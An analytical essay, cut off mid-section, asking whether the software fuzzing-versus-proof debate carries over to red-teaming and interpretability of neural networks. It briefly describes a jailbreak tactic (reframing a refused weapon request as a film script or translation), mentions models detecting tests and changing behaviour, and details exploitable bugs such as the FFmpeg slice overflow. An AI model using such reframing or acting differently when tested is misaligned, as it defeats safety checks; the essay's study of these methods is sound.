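# Where the software-verification analogy breaks for neural network safety

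## The argument borrowed from software

Software verification is the branch of computer science that checks whether a program does what it should. It goes back at least to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small program of his computed factorials (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). Since then the field has developed two approaches. One is to run the program and watch for trouble, and the other is to reason about its text, by mathematical proof or by reading it.

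AI safety is a younger field with a problem that looks similar. Before a company releases a neural network that will answer questions or operate computers for many people, someone has to find out whether it will behave safely. Software engineers have decades of experience with such questions, so people who argue about AI safety borrow from it. Some conclude that testing works and others that only proof is conclusive, so they disagree about where funding for AI safety should go.

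### Three ways to examine one small function

Suppose a server lets another computer check that their connection is still alive. The other computer sends a few bytes of data and a number stating how many bytes it sent, and the server sends the same data back. The function that builds the reply copies as many bytes as that number states. If a dishonest sender transmits four bytes but gives the number as 60,000, the function copies those four bytes plus the next 59,996 bytes in the server's memory, including any passwords stored there.

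This is roughly what went wrong in OpenSSL, a library that handles encrypted connections for much of the web. The vulnerability became widely known in 2014 as Heartbleed. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, classes it as a buffer over-read, meaning the program reads past the end of the memory block it should stay inside.

Fuzzing means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer aimed at the copying function would send it messages with random contents and random lengths, and would very soon send one whose stated length is too big. But it might not detect the failure. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, uses the term "bug oracle" for the program that decides whether a given run broke the rules. Early fuzzers had a crude one that checked only whether the program crashed. Writing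 past the end of a block often causes a crash, but reading past it usually doesn't, so the function would return its 60,000 bytes and the fuzzer would move on to the next message. Wheeler recommends a tool called AddressSanitizer, which halts the program at almost any out-of-bounds read. With that tool switched on, a fuzzer does find Heartbleed. However, a fuzzer generally cannot try every possible input. Wheeler calculates that a program that only adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, and that trying them all on one processor would take about 13.5 sextillion years.

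Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated specification on every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of which outputs or behaviours are acceptable for which inputs. For the copying function, let *n* be the number of data bytes that actually arrived and *L* the number in the length field. The specification could require the function to reply with the first *L* bytes if *L* ≤ *n*, to send nothing otherwise, and never to read beyond byte *n*. The proof goes through the function one instruction at a time. After the first instruction, all that is known about *L* is that it is a number the sender chose. The second instruction reads bytes 1 to *L*. Showing that these all lie between 1 and *n* requires *L* ≤ *n*, but nothing in the function guarantees that, so the proof gets stuck exactly where the fault is. If the programmer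 adds a line that discards the message whenever *L* > *n*, then either the function discards the message and copies nothing, or *L* ≤ *n* and the copy stays in bounds. This argument covers every message because it doesn't refer to any particular one.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification had required only that the reply be *L* bytes long, the faulty function would have passed. Proofs are also expensive, a drawback that the computer scientist Andrew Appel names in Princeton University's *Security check*, where he presents program verification as a feasible way to detect flaws like Heartbleed.

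In a code audit, a person reads source code to form hypotheses about faults, and usually then runs the program to confirm them. An auditor who reaches the copying function sees that *L* comes from the sender and that no line compares it with the amount of data that arrived. The auditor hypothesizes that a short message with a large *L* will leak memory, then builds such a message and tries it. Neel Mehta and his team at Google found Heartbleed through source code review in March 2014, twelve days before engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently with a fuzz-testing tool. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago quote the discoverer's description of the work as "laborious auditing" of the code line by line. An audit that finds a fault also shows its cause, but it gives no assurance about lines that the auditor skipped or read while tired.

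### The network and the two ways of examining it

A neural network is a fixed arithmetic function that maps lists of numbers to lists of numbers. Albarghouthi's smallest example takes one number *x* and returns max(0, 2*x* + 1). If *x* is 3, it returns 7. If *x* is −2, it returns 0, because 2*x* + 1 is −3 and the function replaces negative results with zero. The 2 and the 1 are the network's parameters, loosely called its weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and their values are set during training rather than chosen by engineers. A computer measures how far the network's outputs fall short of a numerical objective, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeats this many times. The weights don't change after training stops. In a language model, the input is text encoded as numbers, and the output is a probability for each fragment of text that might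 come next.

Chris Olah, who helped found the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, describes how they differ from ordinary software in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Programmers start with a design, write source code, and use a compiler to turn it into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor executes. With a neural network, training turns the objective directly into parameters, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

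Red-teaming means searching for inputs or situations that lead an AI system to behave unacceptably. The name comes from security, where a red team plays the attacker, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats the AI version as a specialised descendant of the older practice. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot for instructions for making a weapon and, when it refuses, try again with the request presented as part of a film script or translated into another language. Software can also generate and refine such attempts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes red-teaming as a kind of behavioural evaluation, because it assesses what models do without explaining how they do it.

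Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by the computations that its weights and activations carry out. (Activations are the intermediate numbers a network produces while processing an input; in the toy example, 2*x* + 1 is one.) Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it engages with the network's internals and makes causal claims. Researchers establish these claims by deleting or overwriting some internal quantity and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Olah's talk gives the example of a unit that responds to cars in an image-recognition network. Its weights connect it to units for windows, at the top, and units for wheels, at the bottom.

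Researchers differ a good deal in how much they hope to explain. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as completely specifying a network's computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode (a program written in half-plain language). Barez and colleagues describe researchers who would settle for much less, such as a working monitor or a way to steer the model, without waiting for complete understanding.

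### The usual mapping

Put side by side, the software terms and the AI terms pair off like this.

| In software | For a neural network | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Red-teaming | People try many inputs and watch what happens |
| Formal verification | Mechanistic understanding | People hope for conclusions about inputs that nobody tried |
| Source code | Weights | Whoever changes them changes what the system does |
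| Bug | Bad behaviour | It is what the search is for |

People draw the analogy in different ways. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, comes closest to the pairing of fuzzing with red-teaming. It ranks ways of checking an AI system from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for a human to read). Black-box fuzzing, which it calls "a form of automated red-teaming", is at level 4. White-box fuzzing, which also uses the system's internal states, is at level 5. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure comes only at level 9.

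The table's pairing of verification with understanding is looser. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that AI systems use mechanistic interpretability to help turn a trained network into conventional code, which a formal verifier can then check. In that plan, understanding is a step toward a proof, but the table puts it in place of the proof itself. People who cite the software record tend not to distinguish the two.

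Source code is also hard to match to anything in a neural network. Olah's essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* includes a table of parallels that matches the weights to the compiled binary and the activations to the program's memory. Nothing on the network's side corresponds to source code, which he wants interpretability to recover. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* calls the failures of AI systems bugs, but adds that they are often unpatchable.

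### The two arguments, premise by premise

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could back up their claims, describes the trade-off for machine learning in general terms. Empirical checking can be more practical than formal verification, but it cannot guarantee claims as fully. Each of the rival arguments combines one half of this trade-off with software's track record.

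The argument for red-teaming runs as follows.

1. Large programs contain serious faults that their authors and reviewers missed.
2. Fuzzing found a great many of those faults, in programs too large for anyone to prove correct.
3. Red-teaming does for a neural network what fuzzing does for a program.
4. Neural networks, too, are too large for anyone to prove correct.
5. So red-teaming is the way to find the serious faults in neural networks, and funders should pay for it.

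Donaldson's (2026) experience supports the second premise. He worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before he moved to fuzzing because it "just works". He found real bugs in projects of millions of lines, and the developers confirmed and fixed them. He is writing about software and draws no conclusion about red-teaming, and he thinks language models may now reduce the work of proof enough to change how the two methods compare. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library for randomised testing, supports the fourth premise in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He argues that even a model with only a few billion parameters is "wildly larger" than anything verification tools can usefully handle. He wouldn't accept the conclusion as it stands, though, because he wants a portfolio of methods that includes formal verification.

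The argument for understanding starts from what testing leaves out.

1. Testing can show that a program has faults. It cannot show that a program has none.
2. Where programmers proved their code correct, it had none of the faults that the proof ruled out.
3. They could do this because code is a compact description of what a program does on every input, including the inputs nobody will ever try.
4. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does on every input, and mechanistic interpretability can make that description readable.
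5. So understanding is the way to rule faults out of neural networks, and funders should pay for it.

The first premise is Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, which Donaldson quotes and calls obvious. Barez and colleagues add reasons to worry about this more with neural networks. Two models can give identical answers on every test but compute them differently, so that one fails when conditions change. A model may also detect that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour, which they call evaluation awareness.

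The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises, which are Olah's. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can understand a large network by going through its inputs. But nobody understands an operating system that way either. A reverse engineer can understand one because its code describes the behaviour without listing every case. Olah hopes that a network's weights can be used in the same way, though he expects this to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

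The Alignment Research Center, a research group, is already pursuing this idea. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes the agenda as an ambitious bet on finding mechanistic explanations for what networks do and then using them to detect and address misalignment. Barez and colleagues, who are not hostile to the field, regard the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested.

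### What both arguments assume

Both arguments look good when applied to the copying function because it has five convenient properties. Each argument assumes that a neural network has the same properties, or something close enough.

1. A specification. "Never read past the data that arrived" is short and exact, and everyone agrees with it. A fuzzer's report and a verifier's proof both depend on some such sentence. The corresponding sentence for a chatbot might be that it never gives harmful advice, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses that very example to ask how anyone would formalise it.

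2. An oracle, meaning whatever decides, for one test, whether the observed behaviour was a failure. AddressSanitizer does this for the copying function, automatically and millions of times over. Red-teamers plainly need an oracle. So do people who study internals, because a fault that somebody infers from the weights remains a hypothesis until they run the network and judge what comes out.

3. A searchable input space. If the length field is two bytes long, it can hold 65,536 different values, and a fuzzer could try every one of them before lunch. A proof doesn't need to visit the inputs, but it does need an exact description of the set it covers.

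4. A repair that holds. The fix for Heartbleed took a few lines, and once it was in place no message could set off that fault again. Fuzzing improved software because developers could turn what it found into fixes of this sort. An explanation of a network's fault would have to lead to one as well.

5. A complete reading of the internals. The copying function is short enough to read whole, so an auditor can be sure that no second copying instruction is hiding somewhere else in it. The argument for understanding obviously needs this. The argument for red-teaming needs some of it too, which is easier to miss. A fuzzer gives the programmer one message that makes the program crash. The programmer then reads the code to find out why, and it is from the reading that they know a single added check will deal with every other message of the same kind.

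## What fuzzing, proof and code audit have found in software

Ordinary programs come close enough to those five conditions that engineers can count what each method finds. The counts are large, but they come from very different exercises, so how each count was produced matters about as much as its size. One comes from a service that continuously fuzzes hundreds of projects, and another from four researchers who spent eight months looking for flaws in three verified systems.

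### Fuzzing at scale

Modern fuzzers are less random than the one aimed at the copying function. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues describe the loop that popular fuzzers run. The fuzzer starts with a pool of sample inputs. It picks one, changes it slightly (by flipping a bit, say), and runs the program on the result while recording which parts of the code execute. If the program fails, the fuzzer reports the input. If it doesn't fail but runs code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the input to the pool so that later changes can build on it. It discards all other inputs. The search is guided by coverage, which here means how much of the program's code the inputs have exercised so far.

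Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs this loop continuously on widely used open-source projects. Ding and Le Goues counted 23,907 bugs across 316 projects in the service's public bug reports from May 2016 to October 2020. About 52% were timeouts, exhausted memory and similar faults, which mostly make a program hang or stop. Another 23% were logic errors such as integer overflows and failed assertions, which may do little harm. Faulty reads that could leak the contents of memory, as Heartbleed did, made up 14%. Only 438 bugs, or 2%, were writes past the end of a buffer, which can let an attacker run their own code.

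Some 18,800 of the 23,907 bugs had a verified fix when the study ended. In 13% of cases the bug was flaky, meaning that the same input did not reliably make the program fail again. Developers left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others.

Compilers need a different kind of fuzzer because they reject random text before compiling it. Csmith generates random but valid C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, and compares the outputs of the compiled programs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Donaldson credits Csmith with finding hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

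Csmith also contributed to Donaldson's move away from formal methods. He had spent several years on GPUVerify, a tool that tries to prove that small programs for graphics processors contain no data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. Because such a program may run thousands of threads, GPUVerify analysed an arbitrary pair and assumed very little about what the others might write to memory. This worked for most programs in the benchmark collections he tried, but it produced false alarms whenever safety depended on what other threads had written. Sometimes a harmless change to a program also made the proof much slower for no apparent reason. Then an undergraduate, Christopher Lidbury, adapted Csmith to the language of these programs and found more than 50 compiler bugs, mostly in commercial products,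 with no false alarms. Donaldson's later tool GraphicsFuzz found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver that his group tested. One of them let a malicious web page on a Samsung Galaxy S6 capture the contents of other browser tabs.

### What a proof costs and what it leaves out

The usual examples of verified software are seL4, an operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. Their developers wrote the proofs with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof that a person writes. Donaldson collects figures for both. The seL4 kernel is 8,700 lines of C, and the proofs that it meets its specification take about 165,000 lines, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. CompCert has about 32,000 lines of proof for about 6,000 lines of compiler, a ratio of a little over five. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took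 around a person-year.

The work of verifying CompCert produced an impressive result. Fuzzing the compiler with Csmith in 2011 found no bugs in the optimisation passes that the proof covers, though it did find some in the unverified front end. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) recalls this result. People often shorten it to "fuzzing found nothing in CompCert", which is wrong.

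CompCert's theorem guarantees that the compiled machine code behaves as the C source does, provided the program never does anything to which the C language assigns no meaning. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what else must be right before a user can rely on this guarantee. The proof assistant, Coq, must not accept a false proof. Another tool must faithfully translate the compiler from Coq into the programming language OCaml. The compiler's formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions must match the real ones. These are all part of the trusted computing base, the parts of a verified system that the proof assumes are correct. Monniaux and Boulmé acknowledge that CompCert has had bugs, some of which could have produced wrong code without warning. They also cite an estimate that people find about one critical bug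 a year in Coq, but they think it highly unlikely that such a bug would let a faulty compiler through by accident.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, went looking for faults of this kind on purpose. They took three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right, because machines crash and messages arrive late, twice or never. The team read the code and the specifications, formed hypotheses about what could be wrong, and tested them with a fuzzer that disturbed the network and the file system. They found 16 bugs:

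| Where the bug was | Number | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk | 11 | Crash a server, corrupt its storage or return wrong data |
| The verification tools | 3 | Let incorrect programs pass as verified (two bugs) or stop verification from working (one bug) |
| The specification | 2 | Leave out a guarantee that users would expect |
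| The verified protocols | 0 | |

One of the shim bugs shows how a server can crash despite a correct proof. Verdi's server read a client's request with a single call to the operating system, but a network connection may deliver a request in pieces. When a call returned only part of a request, the server crashed trying to decode it. The developers' proof still held for a server that receives whole requests.

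The zero in the last row is the strongest evidence for proof in the software record. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months, and they knew from bug reports that mature unverified systems have many. But the result covers only three research prototypes, and the team mostly examined source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults deeper in the trusted computing base. The bugs they did find were concentrated in a few hundred lines of interface code, a tiny fraction of what the proofs assume to be correct. The interface is therefore a good target for fuzzing, and the testing toolkit the team built detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

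Language models may be changing how much work verification takes. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the common zlib compression library, in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. They also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns exactly the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes its author's attempt to break the program. The author removed the theorems, because a Claude agent might give up early on code that looked flawless, and then had the agent test the code with fuzzers and memory checkers. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times.

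They found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. They found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes of data, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If a crafted archive sets *n* to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the largest number that fits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and reads the file into them without any sensible limit. This is a textbook fault in the trusted computing base, and it affected every version of Lean released up to then. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads a size from the file and asks for that much memory without checking it. An archive of 156 bytes that claims to contain several exabytes crashes the program. Nobody had proved anything about the parser. (It is also the copying function's mistake again, since the program believes a length that a stranger supplied.)

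The 106 million executions mostly tested for crashes and memory faults, whereas the theorem is about getting the right data back. Lean's type system prevents most memory faults in any Lean program, even one with no theorem proved about it. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, also credited the type system in its summary of the code.

### Fuzzers and provers on the same programs

Most of these results concern one method on software that happened to suit it. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same programs, bugs and computing time. In *Software Verification*, Beyer and Lemberger (2017) tried to do this with 5,693 C programs. They compared six test generators, including the well-known fuzzer AFL, with four model checkers. Model checkers are automatic tools that try to explore every state a program can reach and report any that breaks the specification.

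A small program illustrates the difference between fuzzing and model checking. It averages two numbers, each stored in a single byte, and signals an error if the result is less than half of the first number. The true average is never that low, but overflow can still trigger the error. For example, 62 and 224 add up to 286, which doesn't fit in a byte, so the program stores 30 and calculates an average of 15. A fuzzer would have to try such a pair by chance. A model checker treats the two numbers as unknowns, turns the path to the error into equations, and uses a solver to check whether any values satisfy them.

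In a 2017 comparison by Beyer and Lemberger, model checkers found substantially more bugs than test generators, and in less time. *Six Years Later*, by the same two researchers, revisits the comparison with data from two competitions held in 2023, where the tools' own developers had configured them. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time for each of 1,173 programs with a known bug. The paper reports that the best test generator, VeriFuzz, now found more of the bugs (964) than the best model checker, PeSCo (667).

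VeriFuzz and the runner-up, FuSeBMC, both combine fuzzing with bounded model checking, which uses a solver to examine every possible run up to a fixed number of trips around each loop. The solver can work out the one value that gets past an awkward check, and the fuzzer can then explore quickly from there. Their results therefore can't be credited to random inputs alone. A tool in the same competition that does plain random testing found 293 bugs, a quarter of the total.

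The size of the gap also depends heavily on one category. Of the 1,173 programs, 494 came from benchmarks of hardware designs, and on these VeriFuzz scored 319 to PeSCo's 109. On the remaining 679 programs, VeriFuzz had a smaller but still clear lead of 645 to 558. Beyer and Lemberger add that developers know the benchmark programs in advance and may have tuned their tools to them. The two studies show that the ranking can reverse within six years and that the current leaders include tools of both kinds.

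*Why fuzzing over formal verification?*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, reaches a blunter verdict after using a fuzzer to look for two well-publicised bugs that a prover had already found. Both were in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In the first, from MakerDAO, total debt was supposed to equal the total digital currency in circulation, but a certain order of function calls could make the two differ. The code had been live for four years. The second was in a lending contract that used an 8-bit mask where it needed 16 bits. The contract therefore ignored some of a borrower's assets when adding up their collateral, and could seize an account that was fully covered. Trail of Bits wrote the violated rules as ordinary code and let its fuzzer generate random sequences of transactions. The fuzzer found a violation of the first rule in under a minute and of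 the second within minutes.

Trail of Bits sells this kind of work, and it wrote the post to answer customers who kept asking why it didn't offer formal verification instead. That alone doesn't make the result wrong, and the firm published its code. The bigger problem is that it started with the right contract and the right rule, because the people using the prover had already found both. Trail of Bits estimates that writing good rules is 80% of the work. The experiment therefore shows that a fuzzer can do the remaining 20% quickly, at least for two bugs. It doesn't show whether anybody would have found those bugs by fuzzing first.

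### Language models that read code

The number of lines a skilled person can read closely has always limited code audit. By 2026 language models were doing a good deal of that reading. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using one of Anthropic's models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and ask the model to find a vulnerability. Typically the model reads the code for possible vulnerabilities and runs the program to check them, repeating this until it gives up or produces a report with an input that demonstrates the fault. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers point each copy of the model at a different file, starting with the files the model rated most likely to contain bugs.

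One of the bugs they found this way was in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use to decode video. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, yet the bug had been exploitable for 16 years.

1. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the block next door, but only if that neighbour belongs to the same slice.
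2. To check this, FFmpeg keeps a table with an entry for each block position, which records the number of the slice that owns it. An entry has 16 bits, so it can hold values from 0 to 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit.
3. FFmpeg initially fills the whole table with the value 65,535, which stands for "no slice owns this position yet". Programmers call such a reserved value a sentinel.
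4. An attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices. Numbering starts at 0, so the last slice is number 65,535.
5. A block in that slice sits at the edge of the picture, and FFmpeg looks up the position beyond the edge. No block exists there, so the table still holds the sentinel, 65,535. FFmpeg compares this with the current slice number, gets a match, and treats the missing neighbour as real. It then writes outside the memory it should stay inside, and crashes.

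Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that makes small changes to sample videos starts far from 65,536. The loop that Ding and Le Goues describe suggests why it never got closer. A fuzzer keeps an input only if it reaches new code. A frame with 5,000 slices runs the same lines as a frame with five, so the fuzzer discards it instead of building on it. The faulty comparison presumably runs on almost every H.264 video, and a coverage report would have marked it as tested.

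Someone reading the code can consider the 65,536th slice as easily as the sixth. The reader has to notice that the two numbers have different widths and that the counter can eventually reach the reserved value. Human reviewers could read the same code for 16 years and also missed the bug, so reading doesn't guarantee finding it. The model makes it affordable to have the code read repeatedly. Carlini and colleagues ran it several hundred times over FFmpeg, for roughly $10,000, and found this vulnerability and several others.

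These audits also depended on running the code. A possible bug reported by the model counted as a finding only if the program misbehaved when run, and AddressSanitizer checked whether a memory fault had occurred. Carlini and colleagues say they focused on memory faults partly because these are so easy to confirm.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview and its other Claude models have found in open-source projects. The totals on 2 November 2026 were as follows.

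| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to a project's maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Disclosed to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Total disclosed, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Known to have been patched | 629 |

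Neither the first number nor the total disclosed is a count of confirmed bugs, though people are likely to quote one of them. Most of the disclosed findings did not go through the outside review, and Anthropic warns that they may include false positives. The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers may not think worth fixing. Reviewers also gave priority to the findings that looked most severe, so the 94% may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed. The number of patched bugs, about 12% of those disclosed, is the safest to quote, but it will lag because maintainers need time to write and release fixes.

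Curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, has about 176,000 lines of C and more than twenty billion installations. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by curl's lead developer, describes a report he received in May 2026 from someone who had run Mythos on the code for him. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After some hours of checking, curl's security team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, and that its severity was low. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives because they described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about.

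The method note in that report mentions rechecking each finding against the source code but doesn't mention running curl. Running it might not have prevented the three false positives, because the program did behave as described and the disagreement was over whether that counted as a fault. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives. The developer concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, but he also thinks that AI tools in general are significantly better at finding security flaws than earlier code analysers.

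### What the counts can't settle

Other AI tools had checked curl's code in the eight to ten months before Mythos did, and had prompted between two and three hundred fixes. The developer notes that the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. This may explain why Mythos's result on curl looks poor next to its result on FFmpeg, though Mythos could also have simply done poorly. Donaldson likewise says that whether a fuzzer finds bugs depends on how reliable the program already is, including how much it has already been fuzzed.

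The order in which people run tools can greatly distort a comparison between them. Suppose a program has 100 bugs. Tool A can find 60 of them, tool B can also find 60, and 50 of those are the same bugs. If developers fix what the first tool finds before running the second, the first will report 60 bugs and the second will report 10. From the totals alone, one tool would seem six times as good as the other. Similarly, any bugs that a language model finds in heavily fuzzed code are ones that fuzzing missed, and the ones fuzzing caught are already gone. The FFmpeg results therefore can't show which method would find more in code that nobody had examined.

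Effort is just as hard to compare. OSS-Fuzz's total represents more than four years of continuous computing. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over the operating system OpenBSD, and found several dozen bugs. The run that found the most serious one cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Beyer and Lemberger ran the rival tools on the same benchmark programs, and in their later study they scored each tool against 1,173 known bugs. For OSS-Fuzz, FFmpeg and curl, nobody knows how many bugs there were to begin with, so we can't calculate a success rate from the number found.

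Bug counts also don't measure severity, since a bug as serious as Heartbleed would add only one to any of these totals. The 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs include thousands of timeouts. The FFmpeg bug lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working attack.

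## Specifications: what there would be to prove

Each bug in those totals broke a rule that someone had stated beforehand, such as MakerDAO's rule about total debt. Testing or proving the safety of a neural network requires similar rules. How hard they are to write depends heavily on what the network does.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A specification usually has two parts. The precondition, *P*, picks out the inputs that the specification covers. The postcondition, *Q*, says what must be true of the output. For a program or network *f*, the whole specification reads:

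for every input *x*, *P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*))

The arrow means "implies", so the specification constrains the output only for inputs that satisfy *P*. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) uses this form to define the verifier's task. The verifier must either find a counterexample, an input that satisfies *P* but whose output violates *Q*, or conclude that none exists.

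Sorting a list of numbers shows how much depends on getting *Q* right. The precondition can admit every finite list. The postcondition needs two clauses. No number in the output may be smaller than the one before it, and the output must be a permutation of the input, with the same numbers appearing as often as before. (The second clause compares the output with the input, so strictly *Q* has to mention *x* as well as *f*(*x*).) The second clause is easy to leave out, and without it a verifier would correctly accept a program that always returns an empty list, or one that always returns 1, 2, 3. Given the list 3, 1, 3, the first clause alone accepts outputs such as 1, 3 and the empty list, while the two together accept only 1, 3, 3.

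Together, the two clauses allow exactly one output for each list. The specification also doesn't restrict how the program sorts, and checking a sorted list is much easier than writing a good sorting program.

### Nine properties of a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its networks are the oldest benchmark in neural network verification. A network receives five measurements (distance, angles and speeds) that describe another aircraft, the intruder, relative to its own. It returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right.

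According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the software formulated nine properties for the network to satisfy. Under Property 3, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". This fits the formula, with *P* as a range for each of the five measurements and *Q* as the condition that a particular advisory is not the network's top choice. The property doesn't need to define an aircraft or a collision, because the sensors have already reduced the situation to five numbers.

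However, Property 3 excludes only one of the five advisories. A network that always answered "strong left" would satisfy it, even when that was very bad advice. Engineers can add properties to exclude more mistakes, but the resulting specification may still fall well short of defining good advice for every encounter.

### The labelling function nobody can write

An image classifier receives pixels instead of five measurements, and the specification people want for it is easy to state. The postcondition is that *f*(*x*) = *t*(*x*), where *t*(*x*) is the true label of image *x*.

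Nobody can write down *t*. If a programmer could, they would use it instead of training a network. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. People turn to machine learning because they can't define the task precisely, but they need a precise definition to verify the trained network. Sorting avoids this problem because checking an answer is easier than producing one, whereas checking a label is the same job as producing it. A person can do that job for one image at a glance, but a verifier can't use the person's judgment as a specification.

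The precondition is no easier to specify. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will actually encounter, and that these usually have no precise mathematical definition.

Researchers therefore let labelled examples stand in for *t*. Suppose somebody has labelled the image *x*₀ as a handwritten 1. The specification then requires the network to answer 1 for every image in which no pixel differs from *x*₀ by more than a small amount ε:

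‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ *f*(*x*) = 1

This is local robustness with a label attached. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls the general approach "data as specification". Even this property is awkward to write out. Cordeiro and colleagues report that in VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, the one-line formula takes a couple of thousand lines for a set of small images. VNN-LIB also has no formally defined meaning, so users can't easily check that they have written what they intended.

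The main objection to using data as the specification is that it covers too little. Geng and colleagues show this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They take a training image of a 1 and find an adversarial example, an altered image that the network misreads, in this case as an 8. No pixel differs from the original by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same training image is the closest one to a genuine 1 in the test set, but that test image is much further away than the adversarial example. Any neighbourhood that a verifier can certify around the training image must exclude the adversarial example, so it can't include the genuine 1. Neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images.

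Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, add that a network's answer may be stable across a neighbourhood of images and still be wrong. The correct label has been established only for the image at the centre.

Yang and Rinard wrote a true correctness specification for a vision network by inventing a world simple enough to describe completely. It contains a straight, empty road with three painted lines and a camera at a fixed height. The network takes a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels and estimates how far the camera is from the centre line and which way it points. The function from image to position is hard to write, but the specification needs only the function from position to image, which is ordinary geometry.

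1. Divide the possible camera positions into small tiles. One tile might contain all offsets between 10 and 11 units, together with a narrow range of angles.
2. The true offset within that tile lies between 10 and 11, by construction.
3. Use the geometry to compute a range for each pixel that covers every image the camera could take from the tile.
4. Have a verifier bound the network's answer over all images in those ranges. Suppose the answer always lies between 9.5 and 11.8.
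5. The error within the tile is then at most the larger of 11.8 − 10 and 11 − 9.5, which is 1.8.

Doing this for every tile bounds the network's error on every image the camera could take, provided no car, shadow or puddle ever appears on the road. To specify a pedestrian detector in the same way, someone would have to model every pedestrian in all possible clothing and lighting.

Engineers can sometimes avoid defining the label at all. In a car with automatic emergency braking, a network detects obstacles and a controller applies the brakes. The car must keep a safe distance from other objects, and engineers can state this requirement in terms of positions rather than pixels. They can then ask which of the network's mistakes would break the requirement. But to answer, they need a model of the road, the camera and the other drivers, which shifts much of the difficulty to building that model.

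### Activation patterns as specifications

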